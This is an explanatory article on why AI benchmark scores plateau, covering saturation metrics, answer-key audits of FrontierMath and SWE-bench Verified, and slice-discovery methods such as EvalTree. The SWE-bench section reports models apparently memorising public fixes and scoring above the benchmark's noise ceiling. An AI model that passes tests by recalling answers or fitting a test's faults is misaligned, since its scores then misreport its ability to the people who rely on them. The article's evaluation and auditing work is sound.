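# Blind-spot analysis: finding what AI benchmarks miss once their scores plateau, and building the next version

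## What it means for benchmark scores to plateau

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different AI models to compare them. Each question or task is called an item, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) marks each answer right or wrong. The aggregate score is a single number for the whole benchmark, usually the share of items the model answered correctly. Developers publish aggregate scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators read them as a summary of what the model can do.

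Benchmarks stay useful for one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For example, several leading models passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and the reports for newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 include no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The same paper notes that a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove that the test has stopped being useful.

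Blind-spot analysis looks for patterns in the errors that remain once the top scores have bunched together, and uses those patterns to decide what the next test should contain. A blind spot is a describable group of tasks on which a model fails much more often than its aggregate score suggests. With a description such as "questions that require converting between units", someone can write new items and check whether the model fails on those too. A group defined as "items this model got wrong" is uninformative, because every model fails on such a group by definition.

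### What an average hides

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 950 of 1,000 items correctly, so both score 95%. Model A's 50 errors fall evenly across the benchmark, so a typical group of 50 items contains two or three of them. Model B makes 40 of its 50 errors in a single group of 50 items, such as questions about converting drug doses between units. B gets 10 of those 50 items right, or 20%. It gets 940 of the other 950 right, or 98.9%, compared with about 95% for A.

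The aggregate score can't show which model is better for a particular use. It also applies only to the benchmark's own mix of items. Dose conversions make up 5% of this test, but if they made up 30% of the questions a hospital's staff asked, B would score about 75% there, while A would still score 95%.

Scores on real benchmarks also depend on the mix of items. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose HARMONY, a measure of how faithfully an aggregate score reflects performance across a benchmark's subdomains. They then pruned subdomains that took up too large a share of the items. Accuracy hardly moved on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. It shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which tests biomedical knowledge, and often by a statistically significant amount. The headline score on *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real requests from scientists, looks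 saturated, but the best system's work is on average only borderline acceptable. *K-Bench* concludes that researchers should now study the failing subset rather than the pooled mean.

### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers do not agree on when a benchmark counts as saturated, though some use a score threshold. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a dataset saturated when more than half of the evaluated models exceed 80% accuracy. SNIPS, which asks models to sort smart-home commands into seven kinds of request, qualifies because 32 of 41 models exceed 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scores 91.4% on SNIPS but does very badly on the suite as a whole. A threshold is easy to apply, but whether a dataset meets it depends on which models are tested, and a dataset could count as saturated even if its top two models scored 82% and 97%, which are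 easy to tell apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, rejects a raw score threshold as a universal criterion because models can bunch together well below the top of the scale.

Another option is to call a benchmark saturated once models reach human performance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does not use this definition, because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent and a test may keep separating models long after they pass the human score. Instead, it defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and the best score is close to the highest that the benchmark allows in practice. If the top scores are statistically alike but still well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation.

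Whether a benchmark has stagnated or saturated affects what to do next. Stagnation can end without any change to the test, because a new kind of model may score well above the others. In conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough could end. Saturation leaves little room for any model to pull ahead. The two states are hard to tell apart in practice, as Akhtar and colleagues admit, because few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of either their noise or their ceiling.

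### The saturation index

To put a number on the bunching, Akhtar and colleagues start from the five highest scores on a leaderboard. Call them s₁ to s₅, from best to worst, written as fractions between 0 and 1. A score on a finite test carries sampling error: the same model would do slightly better or worse on another draw of similar items. For a share of correct answers on n items, the textbook standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller effective size,

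n_eff = n^0.5

so that a benchmark of 2,500 items counts as though it had 50. They do this to keep the result from depending too strongly on the size of the test. The standard error of the gap between the first and the fifth model is then

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

and dividing the gap by it gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, the gap measured in standard errors. The index is

S = exp(−R²)

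If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap widens, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

Suppose the best model scores 93% on a benchmark with 2,500 items and the fifth-best scores 90%. The effective size is 50, so the standard error is √(0.0651/50 + 0.09/50), which is about 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. The three-point gap is therefore 0.54 standard errors. This gives S = exp(−0.29), or about 0.75, which puts the benchmark in the "high" bin.

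With the full 2,500 in place of 50, the standard error shrinks to about 0.8 points, the same gap is 3.8 standard errors wide, and S drops below one in a million. The two models differ clearly under the textbook formula but are nearly tied under the index's default setting.

The exponent of 0.5 therefore has a large effect on the result. Akhtar and colleagues publish worked figures for five benchmarks, and the table shows these next to the same calculation with the full n.

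| Benchmark | Items | Gap, 1st to 5th (points) | R with n^0.5 | S and bin with n^0.5 | R with full n | S and bin with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99, very high | 0.60 | 0.70, high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92, very high | 1.40 | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.51 | 0.77, high | 2.88 | under 0.001, very low |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.78 | 0.55, moderate | 4.15 | under 0.001, very low |
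| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 1.23 | 0.22, low | 8.70 | under 0.001, very low |

The five benchmarks stay in the same order, but each moves to a different bin. So it is reasonable to say that LiveBench's top scores are more tightly packed than TruthfulQA's. Whether a benchmark counts as "highly saturated" depends on the exponent, so any such claim should include it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) already applies the defaults unchanged and extends the index to seven writing benchmarks.

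There is some justification for a standard error wider than the textbook one, because leaderboard scores also vary with prompt wording and the details of the test set-up, which the textbook formula ignores. But the default, n^0.5, is not an estimate of that extra noise. It inflates the standard error about threefold on a test of 100 items and tenfold on a test of 10,000, and there is no obvious reason why prompt wording should matter more on a longer test. The default is also very cautious. Akhtar and colleagues treat top models as statistically alike when R is below 1.96, the usual 95% criterion. Under the default, all five benchmarks in the table meet that condition, including Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions with an 11.4-point spread.

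A more basic limit is that S measures how close the top scores are to each other, not how close they are to the ceiling. The formula doesn't include a ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, which its makers refresh regularly, has the highest S in the table with top scores of around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues reasonably interpret this as stagnation. For the same gap between scores, S even rises slightly as the scores fall from the ceiling toward 50%, because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%. Moving the worked example's three-point gap down to scores of 51.5% and 48.5% raises S from 0.75 to 0.91. To tell whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnant, an evaluator has to look at the scores as well as S, and needs an outside estimate of the best score the test allows.

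### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. To choose them, they collected the 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept mainly those that at least five reports used and that had a usable leaderboard. They added others to fill gaps, for example in multilingual testing. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and who wrote its items.

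Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top bin. The exponent affects which bin a benchmark falls in, so "nearly half" is better read as a result of this setting than as a fact about benchmarks in general. The comparisons between kinds of benchmark are probably more robust, since they depend mostly on the order, which did not change for the five benchmarks in the table.

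Older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. The top two bins held 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend is modest and not statistically significant on its own, though age was among the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues fitted all the properties together. It may be more surprising that many benchmarks reach this state in under two years, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of one to three years. Heavily cited benchmarks look more saturated in the raw numbers, but they are also older, and popularity adds little to the prediction once age is taken into account.

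The other consistent predictor was test set size, with larger sets showing lower saturation. This is partly because the formula for S includes n, the number of test items. With top and fifth scores of 93% and 90%, S is 0.94 for a test of 100 items and 0.56 for a test of 10,000, although the models have done equally well on both. Using more items is still good advice because it gives a finer measurement, but the regression cannot show that large benchmarks take longer to saturate for any other reason.

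Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the top models after years of use. Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert design may delay saturation, because crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average and 60 benchmarks are too few to cleanly separate the effect of age from that of expert design.

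Two popular safeguards against saturation, free-form answers and private test data, made no visible difference. Many designers expect multiple-choice tests to saturate sooner than free-form ones, since a model can guess or eliminate options, but the 28 closed-format and 31 open-format benchmarks had similar distributions of saturation. Keeping test data private is meant to stop questions from leaking into a model's training data, but private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and Reuel write in their slides that privacy has "no protective effect", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Fewer than ten of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

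The industry has meanwhile moved towards private tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, with 60% of the weight on benchmarks that have private test sets or held-out answers. This is broadly compatible with the study. Secrecy guards against memorised answers, which is useful even if private tests stop separating models just as soon as public ones, since models can also reach the ceiling by getting better at the task. For the same release, the company also removed saturated questions from its own knowledge test and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined version of 1,000 questions. The gap of 11.4 points in the table comes from 2025 models, and such figures go out of date quickly.

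### What a plateau can mean

The simplest explanation for a plateau is that the models have solved the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself, since convergence near the ceiling is a sign of success if the test is valid and covers a clearly defined skill. Sorting smart-home commands into seven categories may well be such a skill. But solving a benchmark's questions does not mean a model has mastered the field they come from. Two Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a set of materials-science questions, yet one leads the other by 18.7 points on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder benchmark built around materials research and development.

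A plateau can also mean that the test is too noisy to show a difference that exists. If one model's true accuracy is 95% and another's is 94%, the standard error of the gap on a 500-item test is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap itself. Around 4,000 items are needed for a one-point gap to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. Comparing the models item by item can require fewer, because both answer the same questions and much of the random variation cancels out. But a model may answer the same item correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, which adds more noise.

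Items also differ in how much they help to rank models. An item that every model gets right separates none of them. Among twelve models, an item that six get right separates 36 of the 66 possible pairs, while one that eleven get right separates only 11. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined a 406-item benchmark on Indian financial regulation in this way and found that 134 items, a third of the total, provided 68.9% of its power to tell twelve models apart. Items that every competent model answers correctly still document coverage of the subject, but they do little to rank the models.

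The answer key may contain errors. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and so will models that are nearly as good.

The remaining possibility is that the models share a weakness that the test barely samples. If a benchmark of 1,000 items has five on some topic and all the leading models fail all five, each model loses half a percentage point. At a score of 95%, the standard error on 1,000 items is about 0.7 percentage points, so the loss is smaller than the noise in the aggregate score. It also doesn't help separate the models, since they all lose the same amount.

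There is good evidence that models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on public leaderboards and found that pairs of models often give the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement is higher between models from the same company and among more accurate models, especially when both models in a pair are accurate. The effect of accuracy matters most for a plateau, where all the models are accurate. But it is ambiguous, because a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern by marking two strong models wrong when they give the same correct answer.

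*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. It gave small models rough estimation problems, where an answer within a factor of ten is reasonably good, and measured each model's average error on every item. These errors correlated between pairs of models at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that reduce the influence of extreme items. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main cause.

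That result may not hold for models at the top of a leaderboard. Small models make many large errors on estimation problems, so a few bad answers in the answer key account for little of their measured error. A model that scores 95% makes so few errors that the same number of bad answers could account for most of them.

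## Separating faults in the test from failures of the model

Before learning from a model's remaining errors, an evaluator has to check how many of them are the model's own. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model answers 931 of the other 950 items correctly, or 98%. The grader marks it wrong on all 50 faulty items, even when its answer is right. The model therefore scores 93.1%, and 50 of its 69 recorded errors, or 72%, come from the faulty answer key.

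The same 50 faults account for far fewer of a weaker model's errors. If a share e of the items is faulty, and a model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, the faulty items make up

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

of its recorded errors. The table shows how this share grows when e is 5%.

| Accuracy on the 950 sound items | Score on all 1,000 | Recorded errors | Share that belongs to the test |
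|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.5% | 335 | 15% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 100% |

The formula assumes that models never match a wrong answer in the key. Weak models sometimes do, by luck or because they make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, but the trend is the same. Sorting the 69 errors by topic would mostly show where the key is wrong.

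In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Two separate teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, and about 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share is 28% among images that one older classifier gets wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images are what a search for hard cases should find: correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no classifier names anything present.

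Text and coding benchmarks have many faults too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an AI auditor over 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in more than 25.7% of the tasks. That figure includes ambiguous tasks and software set-up conflicts as well as wrong answers, so it is not an estimate of e. Two audits of well-known benchmarks describe the faults in more detail.

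### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Every problem went through peer review, and Epoch AI originally reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

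In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI fixed 123 problems and dropped 5 in Tiers 1–3, and fixed 12 and dropped 7 in Tier 4. In total, it fixed or dropped 147 of the original 350 problems, leaving 338 in the benchmark.

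The first estimate was about eight times lower, although it came from experts looking at a random sample. Checking such a problem properly means solving it again, because a reviewer who only reads the author's solution may well miss the author's mistake. By 2026, AI models could attempt every problem from scratch. This probably explains much of the difference, though the two reviews may also have defined errors differently.

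Scores rose for all models and rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The table compares three other systems' Tier 4 scores on the two versions. GPT-5.4 Pro's old score is from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and its new score is from a newsletter by Doroshenko. The other two rows are from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on secondary leaderboards.

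| System | Old version (48 private problems) | New version (41 private problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |

GPT-5.5's score rose from 35.4% on 48 problems (17 solved) to 72.5% on 41 (29 or 30 solved). Epoch AI corrected at most 12 of the 41 problems it kept, so the corrections alone could have added 12 solutions only if GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem and all 17 it had solved before. Some of the rise therefore probably comes from differences in settings or from ordinary variation, since the standard error of a score on so few problems is about 7 points.

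GPT-5.4 Pro led GPT-5.5 by a single problem on the old version but is 14 points behind on the new one, so two models can swap places even when the rankings are "similar".

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. A model reads the issue and the code and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 after asking three software engineers to review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and dropping those with faults.

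The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the dataset were limiting progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit that followed, which covered the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

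In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the issue never mentions. In one problem, the task is to make a code-analysis tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour outside the description. One such problem comes from a code change that fixed three separate issues in a maths library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

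OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% is weak evidence about the other 362. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a fault. An earlier review by Epoch AI estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were invalid, and nearer 5% under a looser standard.

### What a score of 93.9% can mean

About six weeks after OpenAI published its audit, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If no honest solution could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth* (Ghosh, 2026) calls such a limit the noise ceiling and argues that scores above it largely measure how well a model fits the test's errors. Mythos Preview failed about 30 problems on average. Even if all of these were among the 82, it passed more than 50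 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty.

One explanation is that the ceiling is higher than it appears. OpenAI describes the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in some of its 64 runs. A strong programmer can sometimes guess the function name that a narrow test expects. Epoch AI's lower estimate of the number of invalid problems would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%, so 93.9% would be below or near it.

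The other explanation is memorization. The issues and their fixes are public, so models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't clearly specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

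Anthropic tested whether memorisation could explain its result. *SWE-bench*, a summary of the system card, describes how a Claude-based auditor estimated how likely each fix was to be memorised, and how Anthropic dropped any problem flagged for one model from every model's score. At the reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems and reduced the lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8%, from about 13 points by at most 3.5. Most of the lead is therefore probably real. But the filter checks for copied code and comments, so it could miss a case where a model remembers only the name `edit_only` and writes the rest of the fix itself.

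The score is decent evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6 at this kind of task, but it doesn't show that the model correctly resolves 93.9% of the issues as written. The 30 or so remaining failures are also a poor guide to the model's weaknesses, because every one could be due to a faulty problem.

### An audit procedure

Expert review is expensive, so an audit should start with the most suspicious items. Guo's results suggest that these include items every leading model fails. Items on which several strong models independently give the same answer, but one that differs from the key, also deserve early review. One of FrontierMath's public problems contained an error in its statement, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records that several models had been correctly solving the problem as printed. Agreement among models doesn't prove that the key is wrong, however,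 because models also share mistakes.

A third sign is that stronger models do worse on an item than weaker ones. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turns this into a test. Item response theory comes from educational testing, and it estimates an ability θ for each test-taker along with a curve for each item. In the version Land uses, the standard formula for the chance of matching the key is

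P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, c and d are the lowest and highest chances, and a sets the steepness of the curve. On a sound item a is positive, so the chance rises with ability. A wrong key can make the curve fall, because weaker models stumble on the recorded answer now and then while stronger ones reliably give the true one. Land's indicator checks which direction fits the recorded answers better. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. A model that agrees with many of the wrong keys also deserves a closer look, because it may have seen the answers in training. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses response patterns in a similar way, to choose questions for experts to review.

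People who know the subject should make the final decision. Ideally two of them work out an answer independently, before seeing the key or any model's answer, and a third settles disagreements. AI reviewers can flag possible faults, as in the FrontierMath audit, but they miss some. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, Guo found that two AI judges put the share of wrong labels at 4.0%, while a human annotator put it at 10%. Written reasons make flags easier to check. In an audit of Arabic benchmarks, *Jais 3* (2026) had each judge locate the fault in the question, the options or the key, explain it and suggest a fix. Reviewers of a translated test also need the original, because a translation can change the correct answer, for instance by omitting a clause.

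What happens next depends on the fault.

| Reviewers' finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The key or the grader is wrong | Correct it and re-grade the stored answers |
| The question is wrong or incomplete | Rewrite it and run every model on it again, or remove it |
| The tests demand something the task doesn't mention | Change the tests or the task description, then run every model again |
| Several answers are defensible | Accept all of them, or leave the item out of the main score and report it separately |
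| The item is sound | Keep it and count the failure as the model's |

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems that needed different repairs. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could re-grade old answers. The other was in the problem statement, and Epoch AI re-ran only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This saves money, but weaker models get no chance to gain a point on the corrected problem.

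Human reviewers won't agree on every item. The two relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Guo set aside the images whose annotators were unsure, then tested how much those images could change the result by counting them all as correctly labelled and then all as mislabelled. The 61% figure stayed between 60% and 63%.

The same check works for a model's score. In the 1,000-item example, removing the 50 items with wrong keys leaves the model with 931 of 950 right, or 98.0%. If reviewers find that 10 of its 19 remaining failures are ambiguous, its score is between 98.0% and 99.1%. Deleting just those 10 would give 99.0% but would favour the model, because any ambiguous items it passed would still count.

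### Checking the passes as well

An audit that looks only at a model's failures can raise the model's score but never lower it, because it can't find answers that the benchmark wrongly marked as correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so it may accept a patch that breaks something else. A right answer can also come from an unintended shortcut. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

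Undeserved passes can hide a blind spot. If a benchmark's tests for database code are lax, a model that writes faulty database code will score well, and studying its failures won't reveal the problem. Choosing items by response patterns doesn't solve this. *Jais 3* acknowledges that defects go undetected in items that all the selected models answer correctly. Land's indicator also misses faults. If it flagged 50 items in a benchmark of 1,000, its published rates would imply about 40 faulty items among those flagged and about 28 among the rest.

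The remedy is to audit a random sample of passes alongside the failures, preferably without telling reviewers which are which. The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 100 of the 931 passes in the example and find nothing wrong, the true rate of undeserved passes could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. That would be 28 items, more than the model's 19 known failures on sound items. If they check 300 and find nothing wrong, the limit falls to about 1%, or 9 items.

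If reviewers instead find 6 undeserved passes among the 300, the best estimate for all 931 passes is about 19. The model's accuracy on the 950 items then drops from 98.0% to 96.0%, and its number of real failures doubles from 19 to 38, half of them on items that the benchmark had recorded as solved.

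## Finding weak groups of items in existing results

Once an audit has dealt with the faulty items, an evaluator can use slice analysis to search the remaining failures for patterns without rerunning the models. A slice is a subset of items that share a property, such as questions about trigonometry, and that the evaluator scores separately. The input is the text of each item and a table of passes and fails, with one row per item and one column per model. The output is a list of slices, each with a description, an item count and an accuracy.

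Choosing the groups is the hard part. Some benchmarks label items by subject or difficulty, and early slice-finding methods often relied on these labels, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for comparing language models. Such labels only help if someone recorded the relevant property. If nobody had tagged dose conversions, a model that fails on them would look only slightly weak in pharmacology. Newer methods therefore form the groups automatically.

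A slice also has to include the items the model got right, because a group of errors alone can mislead. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, the user may conclude that the classifier always fails on such photographs.

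### Origins in image classification

Researchers first developed automatic slice discovery mainly for image classifiers. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so the models learned to rely on the drain and frequently made errors on patients without one. Because the dataset may not label drains, Domino turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then finds clusters with many errors and matches each to a phrase. It found the known weak slice in 36% of 1,235 test settings, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

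Nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real classifier, so it is hard to tell what a discovery method missed. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, a test that uses classifiers with planted blind spots. They trained the classifiers to tell whether a synthetic image contains a square, and mislabelled the training images that had certain combinations of features. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them. Four discovery methods found between 43% and 88% of the blind spots on average. On real photographs they found only 9% to 48%, even with a more lenient definition of success. The methods did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, and often merged them into one. Most also had more trouble finding narrowly defined blind spots.

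People then have to make sense of the slices. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of images to 15 participants, who wrote down where they thought the model was weak. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on images that matched each description, counting a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than usual. They found enough images to test 136 descriptions, and 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's slices, 49% for those from PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' method, and 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino did significantly better than the randomly chosen errors.

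A description that matched most of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that matched few. Three people saw each slice, but they all gave the same description for only a quarter of those the two algorithms produced. So a plausible description is a hypothesis that the evaluator still has to test on all the items it covers.

### How EvalTree groups items

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies slice discovery to language-model benchmarks. First, a language model, GPT-4o mini by default, reads each question and its solution and writes a short phrase naming the skill required, without the question's specific details. For a question about seating six guests, the phrase might be "calculating arrangements of distinct objects". An embedding model then turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.

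EvalTree then sorts the items into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. It tries every k from 2 to 10 and keeps the clustering with the best average silhouette score. For one item the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the item's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the item sits firmly in its cluster. EvalTree splits each cluster again in the same way, and continues until no split has a positive score. This produces a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and single items at the bottom. Working upwards, the language model describes each node by summarising the descriptions below it.

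EvalTree builds the tree without using the model's passes and fails. It then computes the model's accuracy at each node and tests whether that accuracy is significantly below a threshold, τ, that the evaluator chooses. It reports a node as a weakness if accuracy is significantly below τ at the node and at every child with at least 20 items. Otherwise it looks further down the tree. If a model is weak at algebra only because it is weak at abstract algebra, the search should end at abstract algebra. EvalTree doesn't report nodes with fewer than five items.

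Zeng and colleagues ran the method on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% at calculating combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Given this result, a developer could collect more training problems on trigonometry, and an evaluator could write more test items on it.

EvalTree gives each item only one label, although a long answer can draw on several skills. *CRAFT* (2026) therefore groups the separate criteria in a grading rubric, so that one question can count towards several slices. EvalTree's descriptions also become vague higher up the tree, because it summarises everything below a node, and much of that summary may not apply to a given item. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs similar prompts and describes only what both have in common. On 256 prompts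 from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, this raised the score for how well descriptions fit the items from 22.6 to 41.7, which still leaves plenty of room for misleading descriptions.

A weak slice may also expose a fault in the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a group of requests on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

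### Testing one slice

Suppose a model answers 24 of the 40 items in a slice correctly, or 60%, and the threshold is 75%. The binomial test asks how often a model whose true accuracy was exactly 75% would do this badly by chance. With n items and k correct answers, the probability is

p = Σ C(n, i) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n items are correct. For n = 40, k = 24 and τ = 0.75, p is about 0.026. This is below 0.05, EvalTree's default significance level, so the slice counts as weak. One more correct answer would raise p to 0.054, and the slice would no longer count.

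The result depends heavily on slice size. An accuracy of 60% gives p = 0.10 with 20 items and about 0.0007 with 100. So EvalTree can miss a severe weakness in a small slice and flag a mild one in a large slice.

High scores also make small slices sensitive to errors in the answer key. With a threshold of 95%, two errors in a slice of five items give p = 0.023, which is significant. If the answer key is wrong on those two items, the apparent weakness comes entirely from the key. An evaluator should therefore read the failures in any small slice before reporting it.

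### Checking EvalTree against planted weaknesses

To see how well EvalTree finds weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues simulated a model whose weaknesses they knew. They wrote down ten mathematical weaknesses, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, and identified the MATH items that involved each one. The simulated model's chance of answering an item correctly was

0.7 × dᵐ

where m is the number of planted weaknesses the item involves and d sets how severe they are. With d = 0.2, the chance is 70% for an ordinary item, 14% for an item with one weakness and 2.8% for an item with two.

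The EvalTree paper compares its method with two others. TextDiff shows a language model 50 failed and 50 solved items and asks it what the failures have in common. QualEval sorts all the items into 20 skill categories. The table shows the results for d = 0.2 when each method reports ten weaknesses. Precision is the average share of a reported weakness's items that involve a planted weakness. Recall is the average share of a planted weakness's items that the reported weaknesses cover. F1 combines precision and recall.

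| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The other two methods covered more of the planted weaknesses, but mainly by reporting broad categories. QualEval, for example, reported linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general, while EvalTree picked out Vieta's formulas.

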